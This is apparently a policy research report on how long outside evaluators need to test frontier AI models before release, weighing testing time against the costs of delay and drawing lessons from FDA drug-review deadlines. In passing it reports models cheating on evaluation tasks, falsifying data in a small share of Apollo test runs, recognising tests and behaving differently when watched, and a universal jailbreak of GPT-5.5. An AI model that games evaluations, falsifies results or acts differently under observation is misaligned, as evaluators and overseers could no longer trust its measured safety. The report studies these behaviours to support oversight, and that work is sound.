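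Hurrying the elicitation can badly distort the result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, which one might expect to suit the model best. METR had to use somewhat different tasks with the Codex harness and didn't manage an exact comparison during the assessment. Still, an evaluator who had time for only the Codex harness would probably have reported a time horizon well under half of what the model could reach.

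Faulty tasks also lower scores. METR read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint of the same model and found that some tasks had ambiguous instructions or relied on tools the model didn't have. Leaving out seven of these tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change was small compared with METR's margin of error, which ran from 75 minutes to almost six hours, and it didn't affect the conclusion about risk. METR also said the correction was biased, because it had looked for faults only in failed runs.

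Evaluators also need time to read the records of test runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from Britain's AISI, analyses 6,390 of these records, many of them dozens of pages long. It reports refusals and broken tools, both of which can make a model look less capable than it is. METR also looks for models that get high scores by cheating. AI systems and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people check them. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

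If a person needs ten minutes to read each transcript, reading 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. An automated search that picks out one transcript in ten cuts this to about 17 hours. But evaluators then depend on the search to catch every transcript that matters, and they can't know how well it does that without reading some of the ones it left out.

Studies with human participants take even longer. They measure how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The UK institute says these studies are time-consuming and need very careful design and analysis, so it can't run one for every danger. Recruiting ten times as many people would make the result more precise, but if the exercise takes each participant two weeks, the study would still take at least that long.

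### Building new tests

The slowest work is developing harder tests when the existing ones are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR couldn't set an upper bound from these tests, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to get one from testing alone.

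Testing models on hard tasks takes a lot of expert time, because someone has to measure how long a person needs to do each task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Once the evaluator had written the tasks, twenty experts working 40 hours a week would need about four weeks to do them.

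Evaluators therefore have to do most of this work between models. METR warned in May 2026 that its task set couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it published results from a harder set in November. That gap was longer than any recent testing window. Extending the window for Mythos 5 would not have helped METR much unless the extension brought it to many months, but steady funding and early notice of what the next model could do might have helped.

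Alignment tests are harder to prepare in advance because evaluators may not know what they need until they see how the model behaves. For example, Apollo learned little about Claude Opus 4.6 from its existing tests because the model so often recognised them as tests.

### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators can save time by asking the developer about things they would otherwise have to test. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning and had shared any methods known to drastically improve performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

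METR relied on the developer even more when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It had ten business days of access but ran only a few tests itself. It based its assessment mainly on Anthropic's scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it knew about earlier models (METR, 2026). No outside team could have run 212 benchmarks from scratch and studied the results in that time, so relying on Anthropic gave METR a much broader view of the model, but it also made the conclusions depend heavily on the company under review.

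Later that month METR (2026) again had ten business days, this time with Claude Opus 5.5. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and it called the evaluation preliminary. It did not try to assess the model's alignment. These two cases suggest that in two working weeks an experienced team can answer one fairly narrow question, with help from the developer and with some doubt about the answer.

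### How long the runs take

The time for the runs themselves is easy to calculate. Take a test with 60 tasks, five attempts at each, and eight hours for each attempt:

60 × 5 × 8 = 2,400 hours

If no runs fail, this takes 120 hours, or five days, with 20 sessions running in parallel day and night. With five sessions, it takes 20 days. The difference depends only on how much of the model's capacity the developer lets the evaluators use.

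An AI agent could realistically take eight hours to complete a difficult task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks with checkable answers. Those are hours of human work, and METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working a little over three times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in about eight hours.

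The same METR researchers found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. If evaluators kept testing at the limit of what models could do, and agents got no faster, each run in the example would take 80 hours by late 2027. The test would take 24,000 hours, or 50 days with 20 parallel sessions. The evaluator would need 200 sessions to finish in five days again.

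Even with unlimited sessions, testing would take at least 80 hours, because the steps in each attempt must run in order. A run that broke near the end would add another three days. Evaluators would probably use fewer long tasks or start the model partway through them, and agents may well get faster. I would treat the projection as a warning about the direction of change, but I would not rely on the figure of 50 days.

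Longer tasks also take more computing. *More compute, more capability*, which the UK institute AISI published in July 2026, measures an agent's work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The number of tokens a task needs rises with the time it takes a person, raised to a power of about 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. The institute estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one.

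### How many runs it takes to see rare behaviour

Some dangerous behaviour turns up in only a small share of runs. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an evaluator has to bring the chance of missing it, (1 − *p*)^*n*, down to 5%. Here *p* is the probability of misbehaviour in each run and *n* is the number of independent runs, so:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 1 in 1,000, *n* is about 3,000. For any small *p*, *n* is close to 3/*p*, so testing for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs.

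Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra found falsified data at a rate of 17 in 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator needs about 1,800 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and 100 runs would give only a 16% chance. By the same formula, Apollo's 20,000 clean runs with stricter instructions are good evidence that the rate under those instructions was below about 1 in 6,700, at least in that task.

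An evaluator might run three thousand short conversations in an afternoon, but three thousand eight-hour tasks would take 50 days, even with 20 running in parallel. A short testing window therefore makes rare behaviour much harder to find in long tasks than in short conversations, and long tasks give an agent more chances to do serious damage.

The formula also rests on assumptions that real tests often break:

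- **The runs are independent and representative.** If a model always misbehaves in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the others, running a single situation 3,000 times will almost certainly miss it. The evaluator needs 3,000 different situations, chosen at random from those that matter, and someone has to write them.
- **The evaluator notices every case.** If the monitoring catches only half of the bad runs, the evaluator needs twice as many.
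- **The model behaves in the test as it would in use.** This is where evaluation awareness does the most harm.

A model might misbehave once in 1,000 runs when it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the evaluator needs about 6,000 runs to be likely to see the misbehaviour. If it recognises all of them, even a million runs would show none. Extra time then helps only if the evaluator uses it to build tests that the model can't tell from real work. Counting the model's remarks about being tested won't show how often it recognises tests. Opus 4.6 made few such remarks but was still good at identifying tests when asked.

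### What extra time finds

No published study appears to have varied the length of the testing window, so nobody can say how many more dangers evaluators find in the fourth week than in the third. The existing evidence consists of some accounts from testers and research on how scores change with more effort.

The best evidence comes from the UK institute's July study, which gave agents increasingly large token budgets. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks about two hours long 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours. Around 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

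A tight limit therefore understates what a model can do, especially on the longest tasks, which are often the ones that matter for safety. But the effect varies. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving before reaching its usual limit. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million. The institute thinks more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

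The effect also seems to be growing. In March 2026 UK AISI reported that larger token budgets had rarely changed the results of its cyber tests until recently, but that since November 2025 new models had made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. An evaluator who saves time by reusing a token limit from 2024 could now miss much of what a new model can do.

The study shows that evaluators who have to stop early will underestimate what recent models can do, and a short testing window is one reason they may have to. But none of this directly measures the value of extra days. An evaluator with enough computing power can run many large attempts at once, and a developer that doubled the testing window without raising the token limit might learn nothing new.

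METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple harnesses, and expected that more elicitation could produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had about three weeks with o3, longer than most outside evaluators have had with any model since. Its statement about higher scores is an expert prediction rather than a finding about what it missed.

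One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If that is right, every testing window with a stated length since late 2024 would have been too short to find them. But the tester didn't publicly identify the capabilities, and the same discoveries might take a week today because evaluators now start with methods that people were still inventing in 2022.

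A fault that appears soon after launch is weaker evidence that testing was too short than it seems. Millions of users try more things in a day than a small team can in a month, so a fault they find at once might have escaped another four weeks of testing. Sometimes testers have already noticed the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively, and the company later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. More testing time would have helped little unless OpenAI had also given those impressions more weight.

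METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 comes closest to a comparison between a short evaluation and a long one. On 23 September, METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, using ordinary access to the model and some information from the company. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. Its longer assessment of Anthropic, which METR dates from August to October, drew on much more internal information. METR now refers readers to that assessment for its broader view.

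The longer assessment had both more time and deeper access, so it can't show which of the two helped. Readers can't easily work it out from the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR also reports that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, which suggests that some doubt would remain after a review of any realistic length.

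### How far AI can shorten the work

AI systems already do part of this work. The UK institute uses them to grade answers against marking schemes that experts wrote, and it checks their grades against human ones. METR uses them to search for cheating, as it did in GPT-5's reasoning. A model that can complete a day's programming should also be able to connect a harness or repair a broken task. METR says it is trying to make its process faster.

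Designing good tests has proved harder to automate. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. An estimate based on humans doing all the test design could be out of date within months.

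Automating some steps also makes the others a larger share of the total time. Suppose an evaluation takes ten working days, and AI can do six days' worth of setup, debugging and first reading five times as fast. Those six days shrink to a little over one, but the test runs and human judgement still take four, so the total falls only to about five. To get it down to two, evaluators would also have to speed up the runs or hand the judgement over to AI.

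Using one model to judge whether a similar model is trustworthy is risky, because the two may share a blind spot or the reviewing model may itself be misaligned. People then have to check the reviewing model, which uses up some of the time saved. But they can do much of that checking before the new model arrives, so automation should still shorten the testing window even if it doesn't reduce the total work by much.

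### Rough ranges by purpose

The times below are estimates based on evaluators' descriptions of their own work. They start when the evaluator has a working connection to the model, and they assume enough computing power and staff. They include the time to write a report but not the time the developer takes to respond.

| Purpose | Rough time | What would make it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating known tests | 1–2 weeks | Few parallel sessions, broken runs, frequent cheating |
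| Assessing a new capability | 3–6 weeks | No existing tasks that are hard enough |
| Investigating a model's alignment | 2–4 months | A model that recognises the tests |
| Testing safeguards | 1–4 weeks, plus a few days after each major fix | Safeguards that change shortly before launch |

The estimate of one to two weeks for known tests is the best supported, because METR and the UK institute each give it independently. But it assumes that the old test still works on the new model, which wasn't the case for Mythos 5.

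For a new capability, the time needed depends on how many of the institute's three tiers of testing a model goes through. The first tier consists of light automated tests, and testing could end there if the model raises no concerns. A worrying or surprising result leads to a second tier, with more elicitation by hand and some testing by experts, which takes another one to two weeks. If that finds a large jump in ability, the institute moves to full expert testing and perhaps a study with human participants, which can take several more weeks. The institute described these tiers before February 2025, when models worked on much shorter tasks, so the tests may take longer now.

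The range for alignment is the least certain, and it comes mostly from the length of the deepest reviews so far. METR's two broad risk assessments in 2026 ran from February to March and from August to October, and Apollo's embedded team will spend four months at OpenAI. These teams study a company's practices as well as its models, so an investigation of one model might be quicker. A narrow question can take far less time. UK AISI took three days to test whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. But if a model recognises every test evaluators can devise, four months may not be enough to learn whether it is safe.

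Safeguards are different because evaluators sometimes get a clear answer quickly. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and one success proves that a safeguard can fail. Failing to find a jailbreak is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, though it gets stronger the longer skilled people have tried. Even a month with the model is little help in testing the safeguards if the developer finishes them two days before launch.

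## What waiting costs and whether evaluators can use the time

Assessing a new capability takes roughly three to six weeks, during which the developer can't sell a nearly finished product. Critics of a longer review period say it would reduce revenue, delay benefits to users and to people who defend computer networks, and let rivals gain ground. They also mention staff time and the risk that someone steals the model before launch. Only some of these effects have been quantified, and the largest figure is a poor guide to the effect of a delay.

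### Revenue, users and defenders

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. That is about $178 million a day, or $5 billion over four weeks. While Anthropic holds back a new model, customers keep paying for the old one, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. If that came to a tenth of total revenue, a four-week delay would cost about $500 million.

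Anthropic went through something harsher in June 2026, when export controls took its best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Customers lost models they were already using, which should hurt a business more than a late launch. Two months later, revenue was still running above $65 billion a year, though it might have been higher without the interruption. Investors didn't punish Anthropic for its six-week training delay either. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), but they had been unusually low the week before, and the announcement also covered several other plans.

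Delaying a model's release can lead to deaths. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new model would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a four-week delay in the cure would mean about 7,700 more deaths. A later release would cause those deaths only if it delayed the cure, and often it won't, because medical researchers could get the model early and clinical trials take years anyway.

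Network defenders have the more immediate complaint that waiting would shorten their time to prepare. UK AISI describes the lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, as preparation time, because defenders who have the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. The institute measured this lag at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If defenders had to wait four weeks too, they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that time.

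They could put those weeks to use. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived the attacks from security patches that had not yet reached users.

Defenders can get a model before the public does. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Defenders would lose little from a minimum review period that allowed this kind of early access, though some would miss out because a developer can't make every hospital and water company a partner.

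Staff time is probably a small cost. No developer appears to have published what it spends on hosting evaluators, but four weeks of full-time work by five employees who each cost $1 million a year would come to less than $400,000.

A later launch doesn't give thieves more time to steal a model's weights, because the weights sit on the company's servers from the end of training and stay there after launch. It does extend the period in which a thief would have a model that nobody else could buy. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, which is a guess, the chance over four weeks would be about 0.4%. Evaluators could add to the risk if they held copies of the weights, but most only send requests to the developer's servers.

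### Ground lost to rivals

Several groups measure how far open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

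The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That comparison dates from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and some of the scores come from only a few tests.

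| Gap between open-weight and closed models | Length | Four weeks as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release (Raschka) | 64 days | 44% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | 30% |
| Average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 4 months | 23% |
| Cybersecurity (UK AISI) | 4–7 months | 13–23% |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months | 13–15% |

The first two rows differ because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap at about 4.4 months and says that it "resets every release cycle". A single figure can therefore mislead, especially if it was measured just before or just after a release.

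Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. If Anthropic had waited another 28 days and nothing else had changed, the gap would have been 36 days. With a 90-day wait, Kimi would have come out 26 days before Fable 5.1. So a four-week minimum would narrow the lead by less than half, while a three-month one could remove it. If every launch moves back four weeks, the lead shrinks by four weeks in total, not by four weeks for each model.

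These gaps are between public products, and a developer can keep using a model while the public waits. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the worry is mainly about China's military or its AI research, what American companies and agencies can use matters more than what customers can buy, and a wait before release hardly changes what those companies and agencies can use.

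American developers are much closer to one another. On Epoch AI's index in late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. Google took 42 days to catch up with Fable 5.1. If Anthropic alone had waited four more weeks, that lead would have shrunk to 14 days, but it would have stayed at 42 if Google had waited too.

### Delaying training and delaying release

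Anthropic's training delay shows how little a pause can achieve when research continues. The company has moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that this six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

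The delay shrinks because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods with smaller experiments, so the training run starts later but uses better methods. Wang rejected a rule that delays training because unused improvements build up in this way.

A wait before internal use slows AI development more, since it keeps the best model away from the people building the next one. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait before using models for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These estimates are very uncertain, and the longer ones generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock got similar results, but they used the same forecasting model,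 so their results aren't an independent check.

While outside evaluators test a model before release, researchers can use it and train the next one, so the wait should slow research even less than starting training late does. This makes a minimum review period a poor way to slow AI down, and undermines the claim that four weeks of testing would set a developer's technical progress back four weeks. The developer does lose four weeks of sales and of learning from how customers use the model.

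### When extra days are worth their cost

Extra testing days are worth having when the added chance of finding and fixing a serious problem, multiplied by the harm avoided, exceeds the cost of the days:

Δ*p* × *H* > *c* × *d*

Here Δ*p* is the added chance, *H* is the harm avoided, *d* is the number of extra days and *c* is the cost of each one. Δ*p* is the product of the chances that the model has a serious problem the shorter test missed, that the extra days reveal it, and that the developer fixes it before launch.

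Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to lengthen testing from one week to four. All the inputs here are illustrative:

- The chance that the first week misses a serious problem is 5%.
- If there is such a problem, the extra three weeks reveal it 30% of the time.
- The developer fixes 60% of the problems that evaluators report.
- Each day of delay costs $20 million.

Then Δ*p* = 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.9%, and the 21 extra days cost $420 million. The extra weeks break even if the harm is $420 million ÷ 0.009, or about $47 billion. Changing one input at a time gives:

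| Change | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| No change | $47 billion |
| The developer fixes every problem reported | $28 billion |
| The extra weeks reveal 10% of missed problems | $140 billion |
| The chance of a missed problem is 1% | $233 billion |
| Each day costs $178 million, all of Anthropic's revenue | $415 billion |

Even the most extreme change moves the break-even point by a factor of about nine. The harm varies far more, from perhaps a few million dollars for an embarrassing fault to trillions for an engineered pandemic, so whether the extra weeks are justified depends mainly on how much harm a missed problem could cause. They are justified in all of these cases if it could kill millions of people, and in none of them if the worst possible outcome is a $1 billion loss.

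The second-largest uncertainty is how much the extra weeks reveal, which nobody has measured. Each week probably reveals less than the one before. If the 30% splits into 15% in the first extra week, 10% in the second and 5% in the third, and the harm is $100 billion, then the three weeks are worth $450 million, $300 million and $150 million. Each costs $140 million, so the third barely pays for itself. Under these assumptions, a fourth extra week would be justified only if it revealed about as much as the third.

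A developer that counts only its own losses would reach a different answer from the same numbers. If it expected to bear a tenth of a $100 billion harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would value the extra three weeks at $90 million and would not spend $420 million on them. The cost of delay to society also differs from the cost to the developer. Some of the developer's lost sales go to a rival, which lowers the cost to society, but the model may be worth more to customers than the price they would have paid, which raises it.

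The calculation also treats every problem as fixable only before launch. A company can withdraw a closed model after launch, so *H* should be smaller for closed models when the danger takes time to do damage.

### Whether evaluators can use the time

The 30% chance in the example assumes that competent people work on the model throughout the extra three weeks. If the evaluator is busy elsewhere, that chance falls towards zero, but the developer loses just as much from the delay.

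Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released at least six major models in the 52 working days between 1 September and 11 November 2026, including Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon. Testing six models for a week each would take one team 30 working days, which it could manage if the launches were spread out. Testing each for 20 working days would take 120, more than two teams could complete in that period even with no gaps between models.

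CAISI looks least able to absorb such an increase. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that it has had agreements with five developers since May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISI as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Tom's Hardware reports that one director, Collin Burns, lasted four days in the spring.

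Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June a House committee had approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise funding for it, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would not itself provide the money, and new staff would take time to train.

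Bloomberg calls UK AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Its recent problem has been getting access to models at all.

Private evaluators have to choose where to assign their staff. Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, when it could have spent about four weeks on each of four models. METR fitted its two short evaluations of Anthropic's models in September 2026 around its longer assessment of the company, so it can run several evaluations at once if some are narrow. METR takes no money from AI companies, so if a law made its tests four times as long, it would need donors to pay the extra salaries.

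Limited computing power also restricts what evaluators can find. In a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks was 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. An evaluator with only the smaller budget would have greatly underestimated the model's hacking ability.

Long runs also cost money. If each one cost $1,000, as the Firefox attacks did, a test with 60 tasks and five attempts at each would cost $300,000. METR gets free model time from developers, so its limit is often how much they will give.

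### When one government tests first

Evaluators can also lose time to each other. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked to test new models before UK AISI did. Politico broke the story, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Stan. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the same office had joined in asking OpenAI three months earlier to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

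An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The administration has since dropped the request, The Straits Times reported, but nothing appears to stop it from asking again.

If a developer allows 28 days between first access and release, American and British testers who work at the same time each get 28 days. If the Americans go first and take one week, the British get 21 days, and if the Americans take two weeks, the British get 14. If UK AISI started only after American agencies had used all 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, it would have no time before release. To give it 28 days as well, the developer would have to hand over the model 58 days before launch.

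Reviewing a model one evaluator at a time causes the most trouble when the testing window is short. UK AISI had seven days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a one-week American review beforehand would have used up all of them. Each additional evaluator in the queue makes this worse. Three evaluators who need ten business days each can finish in two weeks if they work at the same time, but they need six weeks if they work one after another.

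The one advantage of taking turns is that evaluators who share a capped connection each get more runs a day while they test. But two evaluators who split the connection for 20 days each get as many runs in total as they would in ten days with the whole connection. They also have 20 days instead of ten to set up, read transcripts and think about odd results, and more runs a day can't make up for losing that time.

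The stated reason for American agencies going first was to fix weaknesses in their own systems. They could have done that while UK AISI tested the same model, provided that they trusted the British not to leak it.

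## What deadlines do to review: medicines and mergers

Officials were reviewing medicines and company mergers under deadlines long before anyone tested frontier AI models. Researchers have studied whether drugs approved close to a deadline later caused more harm. Merger law has ways to handle hard cases, missing information and reviewers who run out of time.

### How the drug clock works

A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For the two decades before 1992, the agency had no deadline for deciding. Patients and drug companies complained that it was slow, so Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay fees that fund the reviewers, and the agency promises to decide most applications within a set time.

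*PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out FDA's current goals for reviewing drugs. For a drug with a new active molecule, the agency first has 60 days to decide whether the application is fit to review. It then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments, within six. Counted from submission, that is about twelve months for standard applications and about eight for priority ones.

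No law requires the agency to meet these goals, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the agency misses a date, the drug stays off the market while the review continues, whereas OpenAI's proposal for deemed permission would let the developer launch. But missing the goals could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, so it has a strong reason to meet them.

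Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more reviewers. Staff at the agency's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

A difficult application doesn't automatically get more time. The agency may add three months if the company submits major new information, such as the report of another clinical trial, but only once in each round of review. It normally should do so only when the new material could lead to approval in that round. Reviewers don't get an extension just because they are behind. They can turn the application down and list its faults, and a resubmission then gets a new goal of two or six months.

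The agency can refuse to accept an incomplete application. A company may insist on a review anyway, but then it loses its scheduled meetings with the reviewers, who generally won't read anything it adds later. To avoid this, the two sides usually meet at least two months before submission and agree on what a complete application will contain.

The agency mostly keeps to this timetable. FDA figures show that it met all ten of its review goals for applications from the 2024 fiscal year. These figures measure only punctuality, so they would look just as good if reviewers met the dates by doing less. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the proposed programme for 2028 to 2032 keeps the same goals for new drugs.

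### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% had later left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

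The agency said it couldn't reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, or about 13 drugs against 11. The near-deadline rate was still roughly three times as high, but with so few cases, four or five missing warnings can noticeably change that ratio.

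Throckmorton's objection is hard to reconcile with those totals, in which only 28% of the drugs count as near-deadline. The definition of a deadline approval may explain the discrepancy. In the data that the FDA published in the dispute, a drug counts as a deadline approval only if it was approved in its first round of review. A drug that failed once and was then approved just before its second deadline would go into the comparison group, which could hide part of any deadline effect.

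Carpenter and a different team used more data in their 2012 study. They first looked at the timing of approval for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the likelihood of approval did not peak in the sixth month.

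The team then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs. The table gives odds ratios, which for rare events are roughly how many times as likely the event was for near-deadline drugs as for the others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
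| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of a dosage form, for any reason | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The first two results are statistically significant, but the ranges are so wide that the true effect could be small or enormous.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers save time at the end of a review, when they settle the label's wording and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, some staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If this explanation is right, AI evaluators face a similar danger, since they also leave analysis and reporting until last.

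Near-deadline drugs may instead have been riskier to begin with. If reviewers approve the clear cases early, the doubtful ones will pile up near the deadline and may do worse later even if nobody rushed. A 2017 study led by Nicholas Downing offers some support for this. It found fewer safety problems among drugs approved in under 200 days, and KQED reports that the researchers thought the evidence for some of those drugs might have been clearer. But the study also found more safety problems among near-deadline approvals. Carpenter's team tried to account for differences between drugs by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs still did worse in many of these tests, though matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded.

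RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that FDA officials later examined more than 200 drugs and found no link between approval close to the deadline and later warnings or withdrawals. Only 11 of those drugs had been withdrawn and 30 had received new boxed warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Removing formal deadlines might not remove the pressure on reviewers. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. No agency had a formal year-end target, so officials probably wanted to finish pending work before the year ended. Drugs approved in these surges had more reported side effects, including deaths, and those approved in the busiest Decembers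 had even more. The December drugs didn't look harder to review, and companies didn't seem to be timing their applications to get a lenient reviewer.

It is well established that deadlines change when an agency decides. They likely affect safety too, but that is still disputed, and the size of the effect is unknown. None of these studies compares the safety problems with the benefit to patients who got a useful drug sooner, so they don't show that the deadlines did more harm than good.

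### The American wait for mergers

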